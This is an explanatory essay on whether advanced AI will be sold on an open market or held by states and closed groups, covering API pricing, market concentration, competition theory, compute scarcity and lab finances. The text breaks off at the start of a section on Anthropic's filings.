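# Will advanced AI be sold on an open market, or controlled by states and closed groups?

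## What does selling AI through a public API mean, and what could replace it?

An application programming interface (API) lets one company's software send requests to another's over the internet. Since 2020, the companies that train leading AI models, called labs, have sold access to those models through APIs. A customer opens an account, sends text, gets text back and pays by the amount of text. An API is public when nearly any paying customer can sign up on published terms. A bank, a two-person startup and a student can then use the same model on the same day, and it is often a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence.

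It is unclear whether labs will keep selling AI this way once it becomes much more capable. "Advanced AI" here means systems that can do most of the skilled cognitive work people now do at a desk, such as programming, drafting, analysis and research. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean roughly the same thing, sometimes with a lower bar. *What if AGI is Free?*, for instance, applies the term to any application that can do a human job by itself. Current models can't yet do most skilled cognitive work, but they are getting closer fast. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the previous version.

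### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a law firm's software sends a 1,500-word contract to a model and asks for a list of the risky clauses. The text goes to a data centre, where software splits it into tokens, the units labs use to measure and charge for usage. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about three-quarters of an English word, so the contract is about 2,000 tokens. Chips then run the model on those tokens to generate an answer, a process called inference. Many models first produce intermediate reasoning, which the customer doesn't see but pays for at the same rate as the answer. If the reasoning takes 4,000 tokens and the list takes 1,000, the firm pays for 2,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. At the prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the bill is about 22 cents.

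The firm now has its list but not the model. The model's weights, the large set of numbers that training produces, stay on servers run by the lab or its cloud partner. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this arrangement as separating software as a tool from software as information, and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The user can work with the tool but cannot inspect it, alter it or build a copy. Labs also withhold the model's raw reasoning. According to *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give developers at most a summary of it, plus an opaque record that a competitor's model cannot use.

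Because the lab keeps the weights, it can also change the terms of access or end it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company put new prices into effect within 30 days of posting them, and end a customer's contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice. Anthropic may suspend access sooner, for example if serving the customer would materially raise its costs. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5, which shuts down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date on its first version. A business that tuned its product to GPT-5 has to move to a newer model and test the product again.

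Some changes happen within a single request. Fable 5.2's safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) lists other ways a lab can restrict service without changing the posted price: slower responses, tighter limits on volume and document length, and features that only some customers get. A lab that also sells its own applications could use these against customers who compete with it. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because a slow response could equally be due to a shortage of chips. To address this risk, the paper proposes an audit that would compare the service a lab gives its own products with the service it gives similar outside customers, but it reports no case in which a lab failed one.

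### From private beta to standard practice

In 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a live audience that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue", as the journalist Brian Merchant recounts in a history of the company's business model. In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced an API for its GPT-3 family of models and gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. Sales would pay for research, few firms could run such large models themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the technology, which would be impossible once copies were in circulation.

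OpenAI launched that first API as a private beta, chose its customers, and reviewed each application before it could go live. This would now be called a gated release, meaning that only approved customers can use it. Public access, which people now think of as normal, grew out of this more restrictive arrangement, so a return to gating would bring back an older practice.

By September 2020 the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications for access, and OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products while continuing to serve other customers. Nine months after launch, OpenAI counted more than 300 apps using GPT-3, which was generating 4.5 billion words a day. Other labs followed, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) found that most of the developers it assessed let outside programmers query their flagship model through an API, though Google's Chinchilla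 and Meta's Make-A-Video had no outside access. By late 2026 a customer could buy Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Models with undisclosed weights account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to research cited in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*.

### The costs behind the price

Two kinds of cost matter for everything that follows. The fixed cost is what a lab spends to create a model, and it is the same whether one customer turns up or a million. The marginal cost is what it spends to serve one more unit of use: the chip time and electricity behind the law firm's 22 cents. If a lab charges a price *p* per token, each token costs *c* to serve, it sells *q* tokens and the fixed cost is *F*, then

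profit = (*p* − *c*) × *q* − *F*

Epoch AI, a research group, used press reports to make rough estimates of Anthropic's finances in 2025. Revenue was about $4.5 billion and inference cost about $2.7 billion, which left $1.8 billion towards the $4.1 billion spent on computing for research and training, before salaries. The estimates are out of date, since Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $44 billion by May 2026, but the cost structure matters more here than the exact amounts. If competition had pushed *p* down to *c*, Anthropic would have had nothing left after inference to put towards the $4.1 billion.

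Most of the fixed cost goes on finding out what works. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that about a tenth went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A competitor who learns which ideas succeeded can avoid much of that spending.

One way to catch up cheaply is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. An API sells outputs, so every lab that sells through one also sells training data for imitations. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models with its service, and OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, which probably also makes copying harder. Users can also bypass a lab's API with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Increased Compute Efficiency and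 the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that a developer that releases its weights gives up the ability to enforce rules on the model's use and to charge for it later.

A lab also has to divide its compute, the chips and computing time that models need, between serving customers and training its next model. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak demand. When chips are scarce, serving customers uses compute that the lab could have spent on research. Labs can buy more compute, but they still have to divide it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned spending on compute for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

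Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that competition depends on whether labs can control the knowledge they produce and whether newcomers need scarce infrastructure that established firms can ration. Distillation and open weights make that knowledge harder to control, while scarce compute favours whoever already has it.

### Four arrangements

Labs and governments could organise access to advanced AI in four broad ways.

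1. Open market. Rival labs sell their best models to nearly everyone who will pay, and compete on price and quality.
2. Lab keeps its best model. The lab uses its strongest model in its own work (internal deployment) and sells outsiders only finished products or older models.
3. Closed consortium. A limited group of firms or states shares a model and excludes everyone else.
4. State control. A government decides who may build, use or buy a model, by means that run from approving releases to owning the lab.

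These four arrangements are points on a range. The researcher Irene Solaiman has described model release as a gradient. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as running from fully closed through staged release, hosted access and APIs to downloadable weights and full openness, with the developer giving up some control at each step. The four arrangements also differ in who decides who gets access. Shevlane noted in 2022 that this need not be the developer, since governments could regulate the choice or developers could hand it to someone else. An API suits all four arrangements equally well. The servers and metering can stay the same while the list of permitted customers shrinks, so a move away from the open market could happen within hours.

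Combinations of these arrangements are common. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public and offers approved cybersecurity and biology researchers a version with fewer safeguards. In 2026 it lost and then regained the ability to sell an earlier Fable model. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private corporations with shareholders around the world build AGI within a framework defined by a government. This would combine private ownership with some state control, and the corporations could sell to everyone or to a few.

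### What most people expect, and why they might be wrong

People who write about the economics of AI commonly forecast that the open market will survive the arrival of advanced AI and that customers will capture the gains. *Is AI Really Eating the World?* argues that AGI, if it comes, will probably come to several labs at about the same time, because several already have models of similar quality. GPT-4 had a clear lead when it came out in March 2023, but a competitor had roughly matched it within six months. The labs would compete on price, and because another copy of the work costs almost nothing to produce, the price would fall toward marginal cost. The gains would then go to customers, such as drug companies that find better drugs and retailers that waste less stock. The essay expresses doubt that AGI will arrive by 2028.

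*The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) makes the same argument at greater length, against investors who expect whichever lab reaches AGI first to collect roughly the world's white-collar wage bill. Graylin cites a Stanford study of 51 company deployments, in which the best-organised group reported a median productivity gain of 71%. Graylin argues that the company deploying the model keeps that gain until competition passes it on to consumers as lower prices. Economists call the difference between what a buyer would have paid and what they actually pay consumer surplus. If the law firm would have paid $50 for its list of clauses but paid 22 cents, its surplus is $49.78. The study supports Graylin's argument less than it seems to, because it covers only deployments that succeeded, and a productivity figure alone does not show how the lab and its customer split the money.

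Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that concentration in the market for model access fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026. A collective refusal to sell should also be hard to sustain, because if only one of five labs with equally good models keeps selling, it can take the whole market.

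The forecast assumes that several labs remain about equally capable, that they all choose to sell, and that governments allow it. Any of these assumptions could fail. A lab whose AI speeds up its own research might pull so far ahead that no other lab could compete with it. Even without such a lead, *How the AI labs make profit* argues, an advantage loses value as more people share it, so a lab might earn more by using its best model to trade or discover drugs than by renting it out. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* makes a similar case for software: a lab that withheld its best model could build better products than its former customers, though it would probably wreck its API revenue. If prices fell close to marginal cost, no lab could pay for training, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the labs are already in this position.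 The labs that survived a shake-out might then be few enough to raise prices again. A chip shortage could also keep prices well above cost, however many labs there were. And a government that came to see advanced AI as a weapon, or as too dangerous for general sale, could end the open market whatever the labs wanted.

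## How competitive has the market for AI model access been?

The forecast that the open market will last depends on rival labs undercutting one another, and there are now six years of published prices to check it against. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a March 2026 study by Mingdeng Du of Wuhan University, uses the prices of 318 models on 28 March from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach models from nearly every lab through a single account. It also uses 62 launch prices, going back to GPT-3 in 2020, and 3,237 of Epoch AI's records on what models took to train.

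Du's headline figure is a 600-fold fall in price, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The comparison is between the top model of 2020 and one of the cheapest of 2025, so no single product's price fell that far. The figure still probably understates what buyers gained, because Flash beats even GPT-4 on most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

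Falling prices alone don't show competition, since a monopolist will usually also charge less when its costs drop. Du argues that competition became the main driver in May 2024, the month of the sharpest break in the price series according to a statistical test. That month OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's original price, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek entered at $0.14. The timing fits Du's argument, but only 16 of the prices come from before the break. Du's breakdown of causes is also inconclusive, because it attributes almost the whole fall to a residual, the part that chip costs and other measured inputs don't explain. Du interprets the residual as better software, but it could also include narrower profit margins.

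### Market shares

Du estimates that the market for AI model access has become less concentrated since early 2023. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The market's estimated HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 a year later and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. The four largest firms' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%.

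Du classes the 2026 figure as "moderately concentrated" and so sees less need for antitrust action. That label relies on a cut-off of 2,500, but the 2023 US merger guidelines set the line at 1,800, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated. There is also some doubt about what the shares measure, because Du had no figures for tokens sold or money spent and estimated the shares from proxies that the study's methods section does not explain. The direction of change is easy to believe, since OpenAI had few rivals in early 2023, but the exact level is less reliable.

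Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted the tokens customers used on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. (Some of them work for Microsoft or Amazon, both of which sell model access.) They found that the leading company changed often. Anthropic had about half of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025, Google had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in August. None of the ten most-used models of December 2025 had been on sale in February.

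OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running models, according to MIT Sloan's account of research by Nagle and Yue, and many of its customers are start-ups and app developers. OpenAI, the largest firm in Du's estimates, was not among the three labs that led on OpenRouter in 2025. OpenRouter's usage shares are therefore a poor guide to which lab leads the overall market, but they do show how quickly usage can shift.

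Many new sellers have entered the market, but most of the growth has come from open-weight models. During 2025, the number of models that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of organisations making them rose from 43 to 85. The number of companies hosting models for customers rose from 27 to 90. Demirer and colleagues counted ten makers of closed models in April 2025 and the same ten in December.

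### The price of an ability and the price of the best model

"The price of AI" can mean the price of a fixed level of ability, such as what GPT-4 could do in 2023, which has fallen extremely fast, or the price of the best model on sale at a given time, which has gone up and down.

In March 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen, by finding the cheapest model that reached it at each date and fitting a trend. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 scored 33% and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, averaged over input and output. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. Between those dates, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Google each in turn sold the cheapest model that could match GPT-4's score, which is better evidence of competition than the price fall itself. The fitted trend for matching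 that score was a 40-fold fall per year, but the score was a low bar, since guessing on the four-option questions would score about 25%. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

Other estimates are also large. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and co-authors, puts the fall in price at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI in September 2026, put it at 13-fold. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model of GPT-4's class became about a thousand times cheaper in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. The newer version of their paper, published by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, gives the same thousandfold figure. The estimates differ mainly because they hold quality constant in different ways, as *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) explains. Even at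 the lowest estimate, fivefold a year, a $10 price would fall to 40 cents in two years.

In July 2026, OpenAI began selling much of a recent flagship's ability for a fifth of the price. Its new budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier, cost $5 and $30. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the two on 23 benchmarks, of which Luna won 9 and lost 14. Luna scored 41.3% on a test of recalling details from long documents, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%.

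The price of the best model shows no such trend. The table gives launch prices for leading models. The GPT-5 figure comes from the price tracker UsagePricing (2026), which listed it in March 2026.

| Launch | Model | Price per million input tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | $60 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $75 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
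| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 | UsagePricing |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | *From BERT to Frontier Agents* |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | Anthropic |

OpenAI's input price rose eightfold and its output price fivefold, from $10 to $50, between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, about a year apart. The size of the rise depends partly on which product counts as the successor. OpenAI's rate card lists Astra as "GPT-6 Pro", while plain GPT-6, also known as Sol, costs $2 for input and $10 for output. A customer who moved from GPT-5 to Sol would pay a little more for input and the same for output, but the most capable model costs five times as much as Sol. Anthropic's prices have fallen lately. It launched Fable 5 at less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, then cut the price by another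 fifth with Fable 5.2.

The same split appears in *The Price of Intelligence*, which covers 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the posted price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year, while the average price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Almost all the gain in ability for the price came from new models that were more capable than earlier ones but priced similarly. An index that follows the same models over time misses this gain, just as tracking the price of one 2015 phone would miss most of the improvement in phones since then.

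Du's study also found no clear decline in flagship prices, partly because of how it sorts models. It counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A lab's best model drops out of the tier if it sells for less, so cheap flagships can never bring the tier's price down. GPT-5, at $1.25, would count as mid-tier. The finding on price spreads is more robust. Du found that a vendor's most expensive model can cost 200 times as much as its cheapest, and judged this gap about ten times larger than the difference in cost. Yotta Labs (2026) gives GPT-6 Luna's input price as $0.10, a hundredth of Astra's. Airlines similarly sell cheap seats to travellers who would otherwise stay at home and charge much more to those who need to fly tomorrow.

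Labs also charge more for faster responses. According to CloudZero, OpenAI charges half the list rate for Astra requests processed in batches and twice the list rate for faster answers. Anthropic charges twice its standard rate for a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly.

Many customers have spent the savings on better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter through 2025 stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the median token came from steadily more capable models, whose score on a composite of benchmarks rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Few customers used the most capable models, however. The 90th-percentile token came from a model scoring about 0.6, while the best available scored above 0.7.

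### What a finished task costs

A price per token says little until you know how many tokens a job takes and how often the model gets it right. A rough formula is

cost per completed task = (price per token × tokens per attempt) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose Sol and Astra use the same number of tokens on a task and Astra always succeeds. Sol costs a fifth as much per token, so it is cheaper if it succeeds more than one time in five. This calculation leaves out the cost of checking for failures, which could easily exceed the total cost of tokens in legal or medical work.

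Newer models sometimes need far fewer tokens to get the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models on university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini on a high reasoning setting used 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting reached the same score with 5 million. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini and $14 for GPT-5.2, so the output cost fell from about $189 to $70 even though the price per token more than tripled.

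OpenAI made this argument when it launched Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense," according to CloudZero, and OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. OpenAI had just doubled the list price of its flagship, so it had an obvious reason to draw attention away from token prices. The argument is still sound, but it can also count against a newer model. Models that reason at length before answering can use many more tokens than their predecessors, so a customer who switches without changing anything else may pay more.

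The cost of a correct answer also falls more slowly on harder problems. *The Price of Progress* cites work by Erol and colleagues, who found that this cost dropped 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 test but only 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder competition exam. Epoch AI's explanation is that the first model to solve a class of hard tasks does so by reasoning at great length, which makes each use expensive. The cost then tends to fall quickly as later models reach the same ability. Customers who always want the hardest tasks done will keep paying the high initial price.

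### How easily customers switch

Switching software from one lab's model to another's takes little programming. Most providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a switch can require changing only two lines of code (Dubach, 2026, *AI Models Are the New Rebar*). The main exception Dubach gives is fine-tuning, where a customer pays to train a model further on its own data and cannot take the tuned model to another provider. Customers must also retest their products on the new model, which cannot use the reasoning records from a rival's model.

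Companies differ in how much they use this freedom. Dubach quotes figures from Perplexity, an AI search company, whose largest business customers use 30 models on average, but Perplexity sells access to many models and so attracts customers who want many. The Azure records are more informative. By mid-2025, about half of the firms there used more than one model in a given month, up from a quarter two years before. But most of those firms sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that they were trying out alternatives rather than dividing work among them. Azure sold OpenAI's closed models but not Anthropic's during that period, so if a firm also used Claude through Amazon, the records would overstate its reliance on one model.

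Demirer and colleagues compared daily usage of the leading models on OpenRouter for the 20 days before and after Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Usage of the previous Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new one rose, while usage of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. This suggests that Anthropic's customers upgraded and few of its rivals' customers switched. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have mostly brought in new usage. These findings are consistent with the rapid turnover in market shares if much of that turnover came from new work going to whichever model looked best at the time, while existing work stayed with the same developer. The data can't confirm this because they show total usage of each model and don't track individual customers.

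The low price of open-weight models is the strongest sign that something keeps customers from switching. Demirer and colleagues estimate that these models cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens was about 25% in January 2025, rose to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue, who also used OpenRouter data, found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average. They calculated that customers were passing up savings of around 70%, MIT Sloan reports.

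Lock-in explains only part of this. Benchmarks may miss qualities that customers notice, such as reliability on long jobs, in which case the more expensive model could be worth its price. Buyers may also worry about privacy or support, or may not have looked at alternatives. For some work, the lag between open-weight models and the frontier also matters. Nobody has separated the effects of quality and habit well. The distinction matters because a better rival could quickly win customers who stay for quality, while a lab could raise prices for some time before losing many who stay out of habit.

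Buyers often don't choose the cheapest seller, even when the model is identical. Many companies host the same open-weight models, and their prices differ widely. Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day changes in those prices to estimate that a host that charges 10% less processes about 11% more tokens. In a wheat market, the same price cut would increase a seller's sales far more. However, hosts differ in speed and reliability. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, so the estimate partly reflects how that software works.

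### Competition at the frontier

Hosting open-weight models comes closest to a textbook competitive market. Entry is easy, dozens of firms sell the same product, and they change prices often. Demirer and colleagues found that in an average week of 2025, prices changed for about 10% of open-weight usage on OpenRouter, compared with 0.9% of closed-model usage. Most closed models keep their launch price until the lab retires them, and customers save little by shopping around because the cloud companies that resell these models charge almost exactly what the labs do.

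The market for closed frontier models is more like the market for cars or smartphones, in which a few firms sell differing products and compete mainly by releasing better ones. Buyers have less choice for any particular use than in the market as a whole. On OpenRouter, the concentration index within single uses such as programming, marketing or health was between 3,000 and 5,000, equivalent to two or three firms of equal size, and in translation it approached 8,000. Buyers in such markets can do very well, as phone buyers have, provided that several firms remain close competitors and keep releasing what they build. Working out how much of a list price is profit would also require knowing what it costs to serve the model.

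Rivals can still force down prices for the most capable models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its first full reasoning model, o1, in late 2024. Within months DeepSeek sold a reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. OpenAI launched o1's successor, o3, at $10, and by March 2026 UsagePricing listed it at $2. More recently, OpenAI priced Astra the same as Anthropic's Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. This is harder to interpret, because matching prices can mean that two firms are competing hard or that neither wants to start a price war. Two months later Anthropic undercut Astra by a fifth.

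## Would competition keep prices close to cost as models improve?

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic sold identical models, and each spent $1 on chip time and electricity to serve a million tokens. If OpenAI charged $10, Anthropic could charge $9.90 and take every customer. OpenAI could respond with $9.80, and the cuts would continue until both charged $1, since below that price each sale would lose money. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Prices can fall this far with only two sellers, but their products must be identical, buyers must switch for any saving, and each seller needs enough capacity to serve everyone.

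The forecast that customers will get most of the gains from advanced AI relies on this argument. If both labs charged $1, though, neither would have anything left to pay for training.

### Paying for training

A lab can charge more than its serving cost while its model is better than what rivals sell. If it has to recover the training cost in that time, then

markup per token = training cost ÷ (tokens sold per month × months of lead)

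When rivals catch up faster, prices fall sooner, but a lab must charge more before then to recover its training costs. If a lab spends $6 billion training a model, sells 500 trillion tokens a month and has a six-month lead, it sells 3,000 trillion tokens before rivals catch up. It must therefore charge $2 per million tokens above serving cost to break even. With a three-month lead, it must charge $4 above serving cost.

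The lab may not be able to charge the $4 it needs. It has already spent the training money by the time the model goes on sale, and customers won't pay more just because training was expensive. If a six-month lead supports a markup of only $1.50, the lab charges that and ends up $1.5 billion short. The shortfall affects the market later, when the lab trains a smaller model or drops out, leaving the remaining labs with longer leads. So prices can stay at serving cost for a while, but probably not for long if labs have to pay for new frontier models out of sales. A company that makes its money elsewhere, for example from advertising, could keep prices that low for longer.

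Six months is a reasonable guess at how long a model earns well. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Fast growth explains some of that share, since a company whose sales have multiplied will have made most of them recently. The figure also includes revenue from customers who moved from one Anthropic model to the next, so it doesn't measure the company's lead over rivals.

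### Scarce compute

Competition can't push prices down to cost if labs lack the chips to serve the customers that lower prices would attract. Suppose all labs together can serve 1,000 trillion tokens a month at a cost of $1 per million, but customers would want 2,000 trillion at that price. The price would rise until customers wanted only 1,000 trillion, say at $5. A lab that charged less would get more orders than it could fill. The extra $4 is a scarcity rent, a payment that exists only because supply is short. More labs would not remove it unless they brought more chips.

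The extra profit from a chip shortage goes to whoever controls the chips. A lab that signed long leases before the shortage keeps that profit, while a lab that needs more chips at short notice pays much of it to their owners. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had to spend $5.0 billion, about half of its compute spending for the quarter, on compute under short-term commitments. This cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If a lab has to rent at those rates to serve one more customer, they are its true marginal cost, and a price that looks far above average cost may be much closer to the cost of the last token sold.

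Serving cost also depends on how many requests each chip handles at once. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that a model generates its answer sequentially and depends on scarce high-bandwidth memory to do so. Providers therefore process requests in batches, so that many customers share the high cost of reading the model's weights from memory. If half of those customers leave, the read costs almost as much, and each remaining request's share of that cost roughly doubles. A price cut might reflect fuller batches, better chips or a subsidy, and buyers can't tell which from the price list.

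Shortages tend to end because high prices pay for new supply. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic is building up dedicated infrastructure and expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that comes online. Better software also gets more tokens out of the same chips. But demand may grow as fast as supply, because each improvement in models makes more work worth buying. In one year, Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt of computing capacity rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese account of a discussion among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis. A lab that earns that much from its chips can afford to bid high for more.

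### Models that differ

Labs can also keep prices above cost by selling models that aren't interchangeable. For example, a job might be worth $100 to a customer if the model gets it right, and each attempt might cost a lab $1 to serve. One lab's model succeeds 95% of the time and a rival's succeeds 90% of the time. If the rival cuts its price to $1, its customers gain an average of $89 per attempt. The better lab can charge up to $6, six times its cost, and still leave customers with the same gain. Customers would then keep $89 of the $94 that each attempt creates on average after serving costs. If the rival stopped selling, the better lab could charge nearly $95.

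Customers also have different tastes and habits, so a lab that raises its price loses some of them but not all. A standard rule gives the markup that maximises the lab's current profit. Suppose that a 1% price rise loses *E*% of sales. The lab earns 1% more on the sales it keeps and loses the markup on the rest, and the two balance when

(*p* − *c*) ÷ *p* = 1 ÷ *E*

where *p* is the price and *c* the marginal cost. If a 1% rise loses 5% of sales, the best markup is 20% of the price. If it loses only 1.25%, the best markup is 80%.

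Commentators disagree about how much a lab would suffer from falling behind. 许 reports that some participants in the SemiAnalysis discussion were pessimistic about OpenAI because they thought a lab without the strongest model has to accept a smaller market share and thinner margins. Others replied that OpenAI's sales force, long contracts and customers' habit of using several models would protect it. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter after what Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls a rough patch in the relative quality of its models, though it still grew by nearly half in three months.

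Any premium for quality tends to disappear one task at a time. Once several models can draft a routine contract equally well, few customers will pay extra for the best one, and the price of routine drafting can fall towards the cost of running the models while harder work stays expensive. The premium on the best model then depends on whether valuable work remains that only it can do. Such work may always exist in fields like litigation and trading, where each side wants a better model than its opponent has, however good both models are.

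### Economies of scale

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Water pipes are the usual example, and AI models have some of the same features. If five labs each spend $6 billion on training and sell 500 trillion tokens a month, each needs a markup of $2 per million tokens to recover that cost in six months. A single lab selling all 2,500 trillion tokens would need only 40 cents per million. It could undercut the others and still cover its costs, but it would have no reason to keep its price that low once they had left.

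The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra make the general version of this argument in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They found fierce competition among the leading developers, but also economies of scale and scope that could push the market towards a few firms. Economies of scope arise because a lab can train one model and sell it for law, programming and translation, while a specialist has to recover the cost from one field. A growing market does not necessarily make room for more labs, because the leading labs can spend the extra revenue on bigger training runs. If they spend $60 billion on a model instead of $6 billion, a newcomer needs more money to compete.

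The main weakness of the argument is that a lab can match a leading model for much less than the leader spent, by copying what worked and training on better chips. If a follower could match the $6 billion model for $1 billion, it could enter the market with a sixth of the markup. A water company's rival has no such advantage, because a second set of pipes costs about as much as the first. Anthropic's history suggests that a newcomer can catch up, but only with enormous investment. Its first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, and five years later it had $17 billion of revenue in a single quarter, but by then it had raised about $125 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The market has become less concentrated since 2023, as the last section described, so these forces have not yet produced a monopoly. They could still do so if training costs grow faster than sales.

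### AI that speeds its own improvement

A lab whose models do much of its research could make progress faster than its rivals, and the better models it builds would speed up its research further. In the worst case for competition, this feedback turns a small lead into one that rivals can't close.

Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart, and the leader's AI has just doubled the lab's pace of research. Over the next three months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in six. If that progress doubles its pace again, it makes twelve months' worth in the three months after that. The follower is still three months behind, but the gap in ability has grown from three months of progress at the old pace to six and then twelve. In the earlier example, the better lab could charge only $6 because its rival succeeded 90% of the time. If the wider gap meant the rival succeeded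 only 20% of the time, the leader could charge up to $76.

A constant three-month delay also means customers could buy the follower's equivalent model three months later, and they might wait if the work isn't urgent. To escape competition altogether, the leader would need the follower to stop keeping pace, perhaps because the leader had bought up the available compute or kept its discoveries secret. The leader would also need to prevent rivals from copying its progress through its API.

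Anthropic's share prospectus describes the feedback as a near-term possibility. Rijo reports that in the amended version, the company warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz interprets the original filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A prospectus is supposed to warn investors about risks, so such language isn't a forecast, but it does suggest that Anthropic thinks self-improvement could decide the competition.

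The best reason for doubt is that research also needs experiments, which take chips and time. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. AI could also design better experiments or make them run faster, so that limit isn't fixed. But rivals have AI researchers too, and if experiments are the bottleneck, a lab with more chips could overtake one with a slightly better model. The self-improvement argument is therefore strongest if one lab leads in both chips and models.

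### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results a week later. These documents are the best available evidence on whether competition has pushed prices down to cost.

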